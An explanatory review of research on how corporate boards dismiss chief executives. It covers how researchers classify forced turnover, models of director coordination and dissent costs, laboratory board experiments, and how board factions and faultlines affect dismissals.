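# Board factions, director defection and the dismissal of chief executives

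## How boards dismiss chief executives and how researchers can tell

A board of directors oversees a company on behalf of its owners. It appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them, and it approves the budget and the accounts. The chief executive manages the company day to day. Some board members may be inside directors, who also work as executives at the company, and in the United States the chief executive is nearly always one of them. Most of the others are independent directors, who have no job or material business tie at the company and often have a career elsewhere. Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, report an average board size of just over nine members. Their data come from an index of 1,500 listed American companies that leaves out only the smallest, and in about half of their observations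 the chief executive also chaired the board.

Shareholders elect the directors, usually from a list with only as many names as seats. The sitting board draws up that list, so directors in effect choose their own colleagues, and chief executives have often had a say. In some companies, a founder with extra votes, a trust or a parent nonprofit has the power to elect and remove directors. Whoever holds this power is called the appointing body.

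Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, lets a board act by a majority vote of the directors present, as long as a majority of all directors attends. A company's charter or by-laws can require a larger share. Under the default rule, if all nine members of a board attend, five votes are enough to dismiss the chief executive. The directors need not give a reason, though the employment contract may make a dismissal without cause expensive. To act without a meeting, every director must sign, including the chief executive if he or she has a seat. A dismissed chief executive keeps that seat for the time being, because directors cannot vote one another off the board.

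Outsiders seldom see that vote, and often the board never holds one. *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) points out that companies do not have to disclose why a chief executive left, and that both sides usually prefer a departure that looks voluntary. An agreed resignation can protect the chief executive's severance and retirement package. It also spares the company a public quarrel and may keep a non-compete clause enforceable. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) describes one such departure at an Israeli company. The young chief executive was good at launching projects but poor at running daily operations, and the operating figures got so bad that he stopped reporting them to the board. After many months the directors agreed among themselves that he was the wrong person, and several of them told him so on different occasions. He found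 a good job elsewhere, and the company thanked him for his contribution in a standard press announcement.

### Telling a dismissal from a retirement

When a board forces out a chief executive, researchers call the departure a dismissal, or forced turnover, whatever the announcement says. Because announcements are unreliable, researchers use several different rules to classify departures.

Researchers often read the press coverage and company filings around each departure. Evidence for a dismissal includes a report that the board forced the chief executive out, or a sudden resignation for unexplained personal reasons after bad results. A long handover, serious illness or an equivalent job at another firm is evidence against it. Some management researchers instead use a cruder rule, counting anyone who left before 65, or who did not keep a seat on the board, as dismissed. Finance researchers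 usually use the rule Robert Parrino introduced in 1997, which combines press reports with age. A departure counts as forced if newspapers report a firing. It also counts as forced if the chief executive was under 60 and either left without a reported illness or new job, or retired with less than six months' notice.

Results under that rule depend heavily on its age cut-off. Jenter and Lewellen applied it to American companies and found almost no dismissals among chief executives aged 60 or more. Yet departures in that age group still rose when the share price had done badly, which is hard to explain if they were all simply retirements. The cut-off can also distort how the chance of dismissal appears to change with time in office. Under Parrino's rule, the yearly chance drops from 4.6% in a chief executive's second year to 1.0% from the seventeenth year on, and earlier writers took this as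 a sign that long-serving chief executives become hard to remove. Jenter and Lewellen argue that much of the drop occurs only because long-serving chief executives are older.

Gentry and colleagues tried to make the press-based method more reliable. They read the coverage of 4,141 departures between 2000 and 2018, sorted each departure into one of eight categories and published the sources for every decision so that others could correct mistakes. They assumed that a departure was voluntary unless they found evidence against it. They counted 870 dismissals for poor performance and 153 for personal conduct, together about a quarter of all departures. When a new coder classified 200 of the cases, the results matched the originals 87% of the time. A later release, *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2023*, covers a longer period.

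Gentry and colleagues also compared their list with the lists behind three published papers. The four agreed only weakly, with correlations between pairs ranging from 0.43 to 0.62. One case on which they differed was Ray Irani of Occidental Petroleum. Irani gave up the chief executive's job at 75 and stayed on as executive chairman, which looks like an ordinary retirement, and one of the earlier datasets codes it as voluntary. But large investors had been pressing for change, and Gentry and colleagues read the departure as a negotiated ouster, softened by Irani's long tenure and large shareholding.

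With that much disagreement, any base rate is approximate. Jenter and Lewellen applied Parrino's rule to companies in the same index from 1993 to 2010 and counted 879 dismissals in 27,708 years of chief-executive service, or about 3.2% a year. The rate was 2.8% in their regression sample, which leaves out chief executives with too short a record. Turnover of every kind was 11.7%. The dismissals counted by Gentry and colleagues averaged about 54 a year in an index of 1,500 companies, a roughly similar rate.

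Three in a hundred is probably too low. To get around the sorting problem, Jenter and Lewellen asked how many departures would not have happened had the company done well. They assumed that departures in the best-performing tenth of companies have nothing to do with performance, and treated the rate there as the background rate. Any excess at lower levels of performance they called performance-induced:

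performance-induced rate = (total rate − background rate) ÷ (1 − background rate)

The division allows for chief executives who would have left in that year anyway. In the worst-performing tenth of companies, the total turnover rate was 18.7% and the background rate was 7.7%, which gives about 12%. The average across all companies was 4.4% a year. A second method, which does not assume that the rate falls to zero at the best-performing companies, gave 6.4%. Both figures differ from the dismissal rate because they include chief executives who chose to resign and omit those whom boards fired over a scandal. They still suggest that boards push out more chief executives than Parrino's rule identifies.

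Figures from outside academia are much higher, mainly because they are shares of departures, not of all chief executives in office. *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025*, from the data vendor exechange, uses the vendor's own scoring system and puts the forced share at 18.7% in 2017 and 36.8% in 2018, with a record in 2024. Part of the 2018 jump had little to do with company results. According to Fortune (2019), the Conference Board, a business research group, counted 18 involuntary departures that year and linked five of them to personal conduct, compared with one in the previous five years.

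### What a dismissal depends on

Bad results make dismissal more likely, but less than one might expect. In the studies that Jenter and Lewellen review, a chief executive in the worst-performing tenth of companies was 2 to 6 percentage points more likely to lose the job in a given year than one in the best tenth. Researchers call the strength of this link the turnover-performance sensitivity, and much of the research on boards is about which kinds of board have a higher sensitivity.

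In *A Model of CEO Dismissal* (1988), James Fredrickson, Donald Hambrick and Sara Baumrin proposed an explanation for the weak link between company performance and dismissal. The paper contains only propositions and no original data, but researchers still use its framework to organise the field. It argues that the effect of performance on a chief executive's position depends on board politics, and in particular on four factors: what the directors expected and whom they blame, where their allegiances lie, whether a plausible successor is available, and how much power the incumbent has.

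A board's expectations can go beyond financial results. *Dismissing A Tarnished CEO?* (Weber and Wiersema, 2017) cites the French drug company Sanofi, whose board abruptly fired Chris Viehbacher over trust and communication, although the financial community backed his strategy. A chief executive can also survive poor results if directors blame someone else for them. By August 2015, shareholders in General Electric had lost 33% under Jeff Immelt, while the S&P 500 index had returned 92%. Weber and Wiersema think Immelt survived partly because directors and investors blamed his predecessor. This is an interpretation of one case after the fact, and Immelt stepped down in 2017.

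Allegiance is the part of the model most relevant to coalitions. Inside directors who vote against the chief executive oppose the person who sets their pay and prospects, and independent directors may owe the chief executive their seats. Researchers have studied successors less. Schepker (2012) observed in *The Role of Executive Capital and the Market for Alternative Candidates* that research had mostly looked at performance and executive power. Yet a director who thinks poorly of the chief executive may reasonably support that person until someone better is available. If so, directors can change their minds about a dismissal without changing their opinion of the chief executive.

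Chairing the board is one source of a chief executive's power. Chief executives who held both roles were 35% less likely to be dismissed in the data of Gentry and colleagues, and 57% less likely in one of the older datasets. These figures don't establish that the chair itself protects them, because boards tend to give it to people they already trust, and a trusted chief executive is less likely to be dismissed anyway.

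### Looking inside the boardroom

Most research relies on company records, because they are public and cover thousands of firms. An annual filing lists the directors, when each joined, where else they work and how many shares they own, but not how they argued or voted. Researchers can use this to count the directors who joined after the chief executive, or to find who went to the same university, and then compare dismissal rates across boards.

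Surveys and interviews give more direct evidence of what directors argued about, but they depend on what directors remember and are willing to admit. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach warn that directors may inflate their own contribution. Voting records and resignation letters can show where individual directors stood at the time. Listed companies in China must disclose the votes of independent directors, and some directors write letters explaining why they resigned. Both sources record open disagreement, a small and unusual part of what happens in a boardroom.

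Board minutes are the fullest source, but they are also the hardest to get. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach obtained them from eleven Israeli companies in which the government held at least about half the shares, covering one year for each company between 2007 and 2009. The uncensored minutes ran to 4,758 pages and recorded what each person said. They covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, at which directors made a decision or heard an update on 2,459 matters. Schwartz-Ziv coded each matter by hand, noting among other things whether the board followed the chief executive's proposal and whether the directors voted together.

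Boards nearly always sided with the chief executive and voted unanimously. They voted against the chief executive in 0.9% of cases and agreed only in part in another 1.5%, or about one case in forty altogether. Averaged across the companies, votes were split in 3.3% of cases. The paper's abstract gives this figure as the rate of disagreement with the chief executive, but the body gives it as the rate of split votes. Directors tended to split over the same subjects on which boards resisted management. There were more refusals over personnel and pay than over business decisions.

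In 63% of these boards' meetings, directors asked for more information, took some initiative or declined to follow the chief executive. Disagreement was common in discussion but disappeared at the vote, when directors in the minority often sided with the majority. Two of the companies had nearly the same dispute, over a budget that the board thought far too large. One board told the chief executive to cut it. At the other, the chief executive replied that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved it unchanged, so the voting record doesn't show their objection.

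It is uncertain how far these findings apply to other boards. Government ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting and whose reappointment did not depend on the company's performance. The chief executive could not be a director but attended virtually every meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. But researchers who had earlier interviewed directors of large American companies found the same reluctance to confront a chief executive, so the basic pattern is probably not limited to Israel or to state-owned companies.

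The evidence on dismissals is thinner still. Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive during the year or were in the process of doing so, and in at least two of these cases the board had forced a departure that may have looked voluntary from outside. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach had to interview directors to find out what had happened, because the minutes include conversations outside the boardroom only if someone brings them up at a meeting.

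Side-switching is a director's move from supporting the chief executive to opposing them, or back again. The central difficulty with any claim about it is that researchers almost never observe it in a dismissal. They would need to know where a director stood before the vote and how he or she voted, and usually they know neither. Their evidence is instead a difference in dismissal rates between two kinds of board, a director's dissent (a recorded vote or statement against a proposal) on some other matter, or a resignation shortly before the chief executive was dismissed. Each of these is consistent with a director having changed sides, but also with a director who had wanted the chief executive gone for years, or one who never did and went along with the majority at the end.

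Comparing boards is also difficult because directors are not assigned to companies at random. In a 1998 model by Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach, a chief executive with a good record is hard to replace and can use that position to bargain for friendlier directors. The company then has a friendly board and a low dismissal rate, but the friendliness need not have caused the low rate. Conversely, a board that already expects to fire its chief executive may recruit a director with experience of doing so. Researchers therefore look for board changes that the company did not choose, such as a director's sudden death or a new stock-exchange rule requiring more independent directors. Such a rule gives a cleaner comparison, but it changes only the boards of companies that did not already comply, and those companies may differ from the rest in other ways.

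## Why directors who want the chief executive gone may not act

Most of a board can privately want the chief executive gone and still leave that person in office for years. Each director has to guess what the others think. A director who proposes a dismissal and finds too little support has made an enemy of someone with influence over board seats. Economists call this a coordination problem because each director's best choice depends on what the others do.

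*Communication and Decision-Making in Corporate Boards* (Malenko, 2010) retells a case from the business scholar Myles Mace. An outside director openly criticised the manager's press releases at a board meeting, and the company then left that director out of its proxy statement, the document that presents its nominees to shareholders. The director later advised that no one should question the president without being sure they could "count on the support of others on the board".

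### The first director to speak

A small calculation shows how sure a director would have to be. Suppose a successful dismissal is worth b to the director who first proposes it, a failed attempt costs that director c, and silence changes nothing. If the chance of success is p, speaking is worth p × b − (1 − p) × c on average. That is more than zero only when

p > c ÷ (b + c)

If the gain from success (b) is 1 and the loss from failure (c) is 3, the director needs a chance of success above 75% to act. If the gain and loss are equal, the chance only needs to be above 50%.

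There are good reasons to think that c is often larger than b. All the shareholders benefit from a better chief executive, and one director's share of that gain may be small, while the director who speaks first suffers most if the attempt fails. Part of that harm is embarrassment. In a 1989 survey that Malenko cites, 49% of directors felt inhibited about taking a minority stand, and a main reason was fear of looking incompetent or uninformed in front of their peers. Even success may be worth less than it seems, because directors who force out an underperforming chief executive lose some of their own reputation, according to research covered by Hinks (2025) in *Sacking a CEO can 'harm a board director's career'*.

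The threshold is also hard to reach because success depends on several people at once. On a nine-member board that includes the chief executive, where dismissal requires five votes, a director who wants a dismissal must win over four of the other seven. If the director thinks each of the seven is 60% likely to agree, independently of the rest, the expected number of supporters is 4.2, which would be enough, but the chance of getting at least four is only 71%. That is too low for the director to speak up when b is 1 and c is 3. If the seven tend to move as a group, the chance is closer to 60%. Some of them may also want a dismissal and keep quiet for the same reason.

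### Why unanimous votes can hide doubts

Warther (1998), in *Board effectiveness and board dissent*, modelled a board with two outside directors and a chief executive who always votes to stay. Dismissal therefore requires both outside directors' votes. Each has some private information about how good the chief executive is. If only one votes against the chief executive, the attempt fails and the chief executive can eject the dissenter from the board.

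A director who has seen warning signs must now judge whether the other director has seen them too. With the same b and c as before, voting against the chief executive is worthwhile only if the director is more than 75% confident that the other has. After a mildly disappointing year, the director might put the chance at 50%. Opposition is then worth −1 on average and going along is worth 0, so the director goes along. After a collapse in results, the chance might be 90%, which makes opposition worth 0.6. These percentages are only illustrations. Terrible results also raise b, because keeping a bad chief executive now does more harm, and a higher b lowers the threshold.

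The vote therefore tends to be unanimous, whether for or against the chief executive. When results are good or merely poor, all directors support the chief executive, including those with doubts. When results are bad enough, both outside directors can vote against the chief executive at the same time. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu (2012), in *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover*, summarise Warther's result as showing that directors are reluctant to oppose management and often vote unanimously in its favour. This fits the Israeli board minutes, in which directors often objected during the discussion and then voted with the majority.

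Even terrible results do not guarantee a dismissal. If two directors each expect the other to stay loyal to the chief executive whatever happens, loyalty is the safer choice for both. Some event or conversation has to change what they expect of each other before either will act.

### What each director knows and what dissent costs

With only two outside directors, Warther could not study how a larger group pools what its members know, or why boards wait so long. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu built a model that allows any number of directors. It runs in four steps:

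1. Each director forms a private impression of the chief executive, who is either good or bad. The impressions are right more often than not, and one director's error does not make another's more likely.
2. The directors discuss the chief executive, and each decides whether to give an honest opinion. There is some chance that the chief executive later learns what each of them said.
3. They vote, and a simple majority is enough for a dismissal. If it passes, the board hires a replacement of unknown quality.
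4. Everyone finds out whether the person now in charge is good or bad.

Directors own shares, so they all lose money if the company ends up with a bad chief executive. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu call this the equity loss. A director who votes for a dismissal that fails also incurs a dissent cost, such as losing the board seat at the next election or gaining a reputation as a troublemaker. A director who criticizes the chief executive during the discussion incurs the same cost if the chief executive keeps the job and hears about it.

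If directors lose nothing by dissenting, they all speak honestly and vote accordingly, and the board dismisses the chief executive exactly when its combined information favours a replacement.

With a dissent cost, honest discussion changes where the danger lies. Once directors have told each other the truth, they know how many votes there are, so nobody votes for a motion that is going to fail. The remaining risk is that the chief executive survives and learns who was critical. Directors with a bad impression will speak honestly only if

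expected dissent cost ÷ equity loss ≤ P × D ÷ (1 − P)

The expected dissent cost is the cost of dissent multiplied by the chance of a leak. P is the chance that a majority shares the director's bad impression, and D is how much more likely the incumbent is to be bad than a replacement. This is the first speaker's threshold in another form, with b equal to the equity loss multiplied by D.

Suppose a board has five directors, not counting the chief executive, and the prior chance that any chief executive is good is 50%. Each director's impression is right 70% of the time. A director with a bad impression now thinks the incumbent is 70% likely to be bad, against 50% for a replacement, so D is 0.2. The chance that at least two of the other four also have a bad impression is about 75%, which makes the right-hand side 0.59. If the expected dissent cost is more than 59% of the equity loss, every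 director praises the chief executive and votes to keep them, even if all five have bad impressions.

The condition may overstate directors' willingness to speak up, because it compares honest discussion with the chief executive staying in place, as though the outcome depended on one director's candour. But a director who expects three colleagues to speak up anyway can stay silent and leave the risk to them.

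Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu also assume that executives on the board judge the chief executive more accurately than outside directors do, but lose more if an attempt to dismiss the chief executive fails, because their careers are tied to their boss. Adding outsiders can then help indirectly, because insiders become more willing to say what they know when they expect the outsiders, who have less to fear, to be honest as well.

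According to the model, two changes could make boards less passive. One is to reduce the dissent cost, for instance by guaranteeing directors their seats for a period or keeping the chief executive out of choosing nominees. The other is to give directors more shares, so that they lose more money under a bad chief executive. Both follow from the assumption that directors all want the same thing and differ only in what they have seen, which is not true of many real boards.

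### Why boards wait for a disaster

Public news, such as a profit report, can affect whether directors voice their doubts. Bad news makes each director more confident that the others have doubts too, and so more willing to speak. Good news can make directors less willing to speak if it is informative enough to shift expectations but too imprecise to settle the matter. A director who is convinced that the company's long-term strategy is wrong may still keep quiet after a decent quarter, reasonably guessing that the results have reassured everyone else. In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, when the penalty for dissent falls within a certain range, directors are honest if there is no news but hide their doubts after good news.

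To study delay, Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu add a second vote. If the board keeps the chief executive the first time, a very reliable public signal arrives, such as a large fall in the share price, and the directors vote again. By then they have lost money, whoever they appoint next. But each director now knows what the others know, so voting against the chief executive carries little risk. If the penalty for dissent is large enough relative to the loss on their shares, the board never acts in the first round, because its members would rather lose more on their shares than risk being in the minority.

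General Motors is a possible example. Its board removed Robert Stempel in 1992, after the company reported losses of $6.5 billion over the previous two years. The economist Michael Jensen thought the revolt showed that the company's governance had failed, since General Motors had avoided major changes in strategy for over a decade. The timing fits the model, but it would also fit a board that had not noticed the problem sooner.

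Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu cite better evidence from a 2011 study by Ertugrul and Krishnan, who looked at boards that dismissed a chief executive before the share price had fallen badly. Directors on these boards owned more shares and received more of their pay in shares, as the model predicts. The companies did not perform worse afterwards than a comparison group, so the early dismissals were probably not mistakes. But these companies also had more institutional investors and better governance in general, and attentive owners could bring about early dismissals without making directors any less afraid of each other.

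### When directors misjudge their colleagues

In these models, directors are uncertain about their colleagues' views but not systematically wrong about them. Real directors may underestimate how many of their colleagues also want the chief executive gone. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject something but each believes that the others accept it, so they take one another's silence for agreement.

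Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, looked for this in boards by surveying outside directors at medium-sized American companies, more than 200 of them according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They wanted to find out whether directors of companies that were doing badly knew how many of their colleagues were worried about the strategy.

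Directors tended to underestimate how far their fellow directors shared their concerns about the company's strategy. The more they underestimated this, the less likely they were to raise their concerns at meetings, and the less likely the board was to change a failing strategy. How much they underestimated it depended on how similar the outside directors were in gender, education and career, and on how many of them were friends with each other.

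An error of this kind can matter a lot near the threshold. The director who needs four of seven colleagues has a 97% chance of success if each colleague is really 80% likely to agree. If the director believes the figure is 60%, the chance seems to be 71%. With b at 1 and c at 3, that is too low for the director to act, so an almost certain majority never forms. A few frank conversations would be enough to correct the mistake, but they would not help if the pessimism were justified.

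Westphal and Bednar studied directors' worries about strategy, not about whether the chief executive should stay. Directors may be more guarded about a dismissal, since it is harder to discuss in front of the chief executive. If so, their estimates of one another's views would be less accurate, but this is a guess. The results also rely on directors' reports about their own boards, and a company's strategy may persist for reasons unrelated to the directors' silence.

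The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a group called PEERS that was considering something unlawful. When one board member finally objected, several others quickly agreed that they had been uncomfortable too. She had either judged correctly that a majority privately agreed with her or been lucky. Even so, the turmoil that followed between her and other members began the decline that ended the group.

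### Boards in the laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because the researchers decide what each participant knows and wants. In *Corporate Board Composition, Protocols, and Voting Behavior* (2003), Gillette, Noe and Rebello had groups of people vote as if they were boards. They extended this work in *Board structures around the world*, with nearly the same procedure and higher pay.

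In the later experiment, students formed groups of seven and took one of two roles, which the researchers described to them in neutral language. "Insiders" knew whether a proposed project was good or bad, but either way they earned more if the group accepted it (at least $2.70) than if the group rejected it (at most $1.80). "Watchdogs" did not know the project's quality. They earned $2.10 if the group accepted a good project, $0.30 if it accepted a bad one and $1.50 if it rejected the project. Since good and bad projects were equally likely, a watchdog who learned nothing from the insiders would earn more on average by blocking every project.

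In each round, the whole group talked first, and then the insiders and watchdogs talked separately. The insiders then watched one of them draw a chip from a bucket to set the project's quality, and returned for another discussion. Everyone voted in private. Insiders voted yes or no, watchdogs voted no or abstained, and the project went ahead if yes votes outnumbered no votes. If any insider voted against the majority, there was a 20% chance that all the insiders lost $0.75. A session lasted ten rounds, though the students did not know this in advance.

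The boards mostly avoided an outcome that was possible in theory, in which the insiders agree to recommend every project, the watchdogs expect this and block everything, and both sides earn less than if the insiders had been honest. In the main sessions, which reshuffled the groups after each round, boards with a watchdog majority made the right decision at least 93% of the time. The figure was 80% when the watchdogs sat on a separate supervisory board, which tended to reject good projects. It was 62% on boards with four insiders and three watchdogs, where accepting every project would have been right about half the time. In the earlier experiment, groups made up only of insiders had almost always served their own interests.

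These results suggest that a majority can coordinate easily when its members know they want the same thing. Watchdogs knew each other's payoffs exactly and could talk with no insider present. Directors considering a dismissal often do not know exactly what the other directors want, and they have to arrange to talk without insiders.

The experiments are a poor test of whether the personal consequences of dissent deter directors. Gillette and colleagues found in 2003 that penalties for dissent had little impact, but the penalty fell on every insider, not just the one who had dissented. In the later version, the expected penalty was 15 cents, while an insider gained at least 90 cents from having a project accepted. Participants also did not risk their careers or vote on whether to remove a member of the group.

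Another objection is that the participants were students. Gillette and colleagues reply that professionals and students behaved in broadly the same way in several market experiments, and that the size of the payments has little effect in simple games if people are paid fairly for their time. They also argue that deciding whether to trust a better-informed person with selfish interests is an old human problem, which most people solve in similar ways. This is a fair defence of the finding that watchdog majorities encourage honesty, but it is less reassuring about fear and loyalty, because the students had not spent years in meetings together or been chosen with the help of a chief executive.

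### Sounding out colleagues before the meeting

A director who is unsure of the votes can ask colleagues privately before any meeting. At one of the Israeli companies, the directors agreed that the chief executive was the wrong person for the job before several of them told him so. Asking privately is less risky than proposing a motion that might fail, and it can reveal a majority that nobody knew existed.

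In Malenko's model, pressure to conform can make such conversations more likely. Each director holds one piece of the information that the board needs, and dislikes taking a position far from the average of the others. Without prior discussion, directors give their own information only 1 ÷ (1 + N × r) of the weight it should have, where N is the number of directors and r is the strength of the wish to conform. With nine directors and an r of one third, that is a quarter. But directors who know that they will give way at the meeting have a strong reason to persuade the others first, even if this takes time and effort. Malenko finds that a moderate wish to conform can therefore improve decisions. The benefit disappears if the wish is too strong or if talking takes too much time and effort.

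Directors who discuss removing the chief executive run the risk that the chief executive may notice. A special meeting of the outside directors is itself a warning. Since 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq have required listed companies to hold regular sessions without management, and Malenko argues that this probably made private discussion much easier. The chief executive cannot infer anything from a session that was already scheduled. Before this rule, directors at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had very little contact outside board meetings, according to a US Senate report.

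People who attend a regular session can still repeat what was said there. In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, directors would always be honest if there were no chance of a leak, however severe the punishment for dissent. Each further conversation raises that chance. If each colleague is 95% likely to keep a secret, a director who confides in four of them faces an almost one in five chance that somebody will warn the chief executive. Close allies are the safest people to ask, but the director could have guessed their answers. It is more useful to ask colleagues whose votes are in doubt, though they are also more likely to talk.

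A colleague who expects the attempt to fail may warn the chief executive to gain their gratitude and avoid suspicion of having taken part. Even a director who agreed in private that the chief executive should go may do this after deciding that there are too few votes. The chief executive can then speak to the undecided directors one at a time, or try to have the critics replaced. A secret ballot offers limited protection because, as Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu point out, a chief executive who cannot tell who voted against them can try to replace the whole board. Directors who have found a majority therefore have good reason to hold the vote quickly, before anyone in it reconsiders.

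## Board factions and rival executives

A faction is a group of directors who tend to act together because, for example, they have had similar careers, want the same things from the company or owe their seats to the same sponsor, such as a founding family or a large investor. Its members have a good idea where the others stand before anyone mentions a dismissal, so they have less to fear from sounding each other out. A hostile faction can therefore organise a dismissal more easily than scattered critics can. But the chief executive may have a faction too, and the executives best placed to take over the job may belong to it.

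### Where factions come from

Researchers usually look for factions by searching for faultlines. *Corporate performance and CEO dismissal* (Vandebeek, Voordeckers and colleagues, 2021) describes a faultline as a hypothetical line that splits a group into subgroups whose members resemble each other on several traits at once. A faultline depends more on how these traits line up than on how varied the group is.

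Suppose that half the directors on an eight-member board are over 60, half are men and half come from finance. If the same four directors are over 60, male and from finance, the board splits into two groups that differ on all three traits. If the eight directors cover every combination of the three traits, the board is just as diverse, but any split separates some directors who are alike in at least one of them.

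One way to measure this compares a director's average distance from the rest of their own subgroup (a) with their average distance from the other subgroup (b):

score = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

The board's score is the average of its directors' scores. If distance is the number of traits on which two directors differ, the first board scores 1, the maximum. Splitting the second board by gender, or by either of the other traits, gives a score of one third.

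A faultline can be based on traits that give people a social identity, such as age and gender, or on job-related traits, such as education and work experience. *Faults and Faultlines* (2022) argues that different types of faultline affect dismissals differently. Vandebeek and colleagues expect identity to matter most when a group carries out a specific task with a common goal, such as firing a failing chief executive.

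Other groups have a dividing line from the start because their members represent different organisations. Li and Hambrick (2005), in *Factional Groups*, give joint ventures and merger teams as examples. In their model, large demographic differences between the two sides lead to conflict and disintegration, and then to poor performance. Data from 71 joint venture management groups supported the model. *Board Task‐related Faultlines and Firm Performance* applies a similar idea to boards that include both executives and non-executives, treating the two groups as factions that already exist. The comparison is imperfect because joint venture managers work together every day, while directors meet only occasionally.

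A divided board may find it harder to dismiss a chief executive. Vandebeek and colleagues studied Belgian listed companies from 2006 to 2014 and measured faultlines, which are divisions into subgroups, based on directors' age, gender and family membership. On boards with such faultlines, chief executive turnover depended less on company performance. The effect was stronger on boards that did not evaluate their own work and on boards with more committees. Vandebeek and colleagues think that directors in a divided group identify less with the board as a whole, and that evaluation brings them back together. They also cite a 2018 study of American companies by Van Peteghem and colleagues, which found a similar effect for faultlines based on a broader mix of traits.

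Identity may be only part of the explanation in Belgium, where large shareholders control many companies. A faultline based partly on family membership could separate the owners' relatives from the other directors. A failing chief executive might then keep the job because the family wants them to stay, regardless of how the other directors feel about the board.

### The chief executive's own subgroup

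A faultline measure shows that a board is divided, but not which side the chief executive is on. *Can powerful allies protect the CEO against performance declines?* (You, Shin and Chung, 2023) addressed this by using data on S&P 500 boards from 1998 to 2018 to identify the chief executive's subgroup, meaning the directors who share social identities with the chief executive. According to a summary by the Strategic Management Society, whose journal published the paper, a board often contains two, three or even four subgroups, whose members may share traits such as gender, race, age, values and background.

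The power of the subgroup of directors who resemble the chief executive depends on how many members it has and how powerful each of them is. Subgroups of the same size can therefore differ in how much protection they offer. You, Shin and Chung found that a powerful subgroup lowered the risk of dismissal, but the mere existence of one had no significant effect.

This does not quite fit the Belgian results, in which a divided board was enough by itself to weaken the response to bad performance. But the two studies address different questions. Division could make it harder for directors to act together without helping the chief executive in ordinary years, and a Belgian faultline that follows family lines may already reflect a powerful subgroup.

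The protection was stronger when performance declined. You, Shin and Chung argue that this is because members of the subgroup fear losing an ally, and the resources or favours that come with the relationship, when the chief executive comes under attack. The members start to think in terms of "us" and "them", become more cohesive and use their influence to defend the chief executive.

A powerful subgroup can reduce the risk of dismissal more after bad results partly because the risk is higher to begin with. Suppose the yearly risk is 1% after good results and 6% after bad ones, and the subgroup always halves it. The subgroup then removes half a percentage point of risk in good years and three points in bad years, although its members behave no differently. The argument about fear and cohesion is needed only if the subgroup also reduces the risk by a larger proportion in bad years.

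A powerful chief executive may also be worth keeping. Zheng, in *Powerful CEOs in uncertain times*, finds that boards dismiss powerful chief executives less often when conditions are uncertain, and that these chief executives perform better without receiving more pay. Zheng suggests that they can act faster and are more willing to share information with the board. The research is about the power of individuals, but the same doubt applies to subgroups. Capable directors may gather around a capable chief executive, and a board that keeps one through a bad year could be making a sound decision.

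### Winning over undecided directors

The chief executive's subgroup is often a minority, so it needs support from other directors. Zhang and Greve (2019), in *Dominant coalitions directing acquisitions*, criticise earlier research for only counting the directors likely to favour each side. They draw on an older theory of organisations, in which a coalition starts with people who share an interest and grows by recruiting those who are neutral, torn or undecided.

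They describe three parts to this process. Members of each subgroup stay in touch, sometimes covertly. The most committed members then court undecided directors. Finally, both sides can use the formal meeting to persuade others and to present an appearance of consensus. An undecided director will also consider whether opposing a strong subgroup now will make it harder to get their own way later. This favours the stronger side and gives directors a reason to join it without agreeing with it.

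A chief executive's allies can matter even when they have few votes. Suppose a nine-member board consists of the chief executive, two firm allies, three directors who want a dismissal and three who are undecided. The critics need two of the undecided directors for a majority. If each undecided director has an independent 50% chance of joining them, the critics have a 50% chance of success. If the allies use their influence to lower each undecided director's chance of joining to 30%, the critics' chance of success falls to about 22%.

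Zhang and Greve tested their theory on acquisitions, not dismissals. They collected data on 31,442 purchases of shares or assets by listed Chinese companies between 2000 and 2012. The boards averaged 9.9 members and often included both directors with state experience and directors with market experience. State experience meant having worked for a state agency or a state-owned bank. Market experience meant having studied or worked in an English-speaking country, or owning shares in the company. A director with neither kind of experience was open to recruitment, and one with both was a weaker member of the state side.

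Zhang and Greve expected directors with state experience to prefer purchases from a company with a common shareholder, or deals that the state had arranged. They expected directors with market experience to prefer targets that the company had found itself.

To estimate how strong a state coalition each board could form, they used three measures:

- a score for the whole board, based on the mix of experience and giving more weight to older directors, as a sign of status
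- the size and leanings of the largest subgroup, which they found with the faultline measure described above
- a rule of thumb based on whether one side had a majority, either alone or with the help of uncommitted directors.

On boards with a weak state side, the predicted probability that an acquisition would be a market deal rose from 50% to 75% as profitability rose above the company's own recent level, but fell from 50% to 34% as profitability rose above the industry average. These probabilities changed much less on boards with a strong state side. The three measures gave broadly similar results.

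When a company performed below its own past level or the industry average, the state side's effect on acquisitions was no longer statistically significant once Zhang and Greve allowed for differences between years. They suggest that directors have more freedom to follow their preferences when results are good. You, Shin and Chung found the opposite for dismissals, with the chief executive's allies mattering most in bad times. Both findings could be true, because a good year gives a board more money for acquisitions but seldom a reason to discuss replacing the chief executive.

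A second test failed. Zhang and Greve expected boards with a strong state side to turn to state-owned banks for loans when performance moved away from its usual level, but these boards borrowed in the same pattern whatever the results. They argue that directors with state experience care less about profitability, so a change in profits may not prompt them to act. The explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after seeing the result.

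### How far shared traits reveal allegiance

All of these researchers inferred factions from age, gender, family or career history, without observing one at work, and then checked whether boards with a particular mix made different decisions. Greve acknowledges this in the governance magazine Board Agenda, writing that the data allowed the researchers to "intuit the political manoeuvring" behind the scenes. He adds that almost any similarity, including a shared university or home region, can help to bind allies, and that even a sponsor's inner circle may resist a weak proposal.

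A director's resemblance to the chief executive can be a useful sign of loyalty on average and still be a poor guide to individual directors. Suppose that 60% of directors who resemble the chief executive are loyal, compared with 40% of those who do not. Across thousands of boards, that difference could show up in dismissal rates. But someone who used resemblance to predict each director's vote on a single board would be wrong four times in ten.

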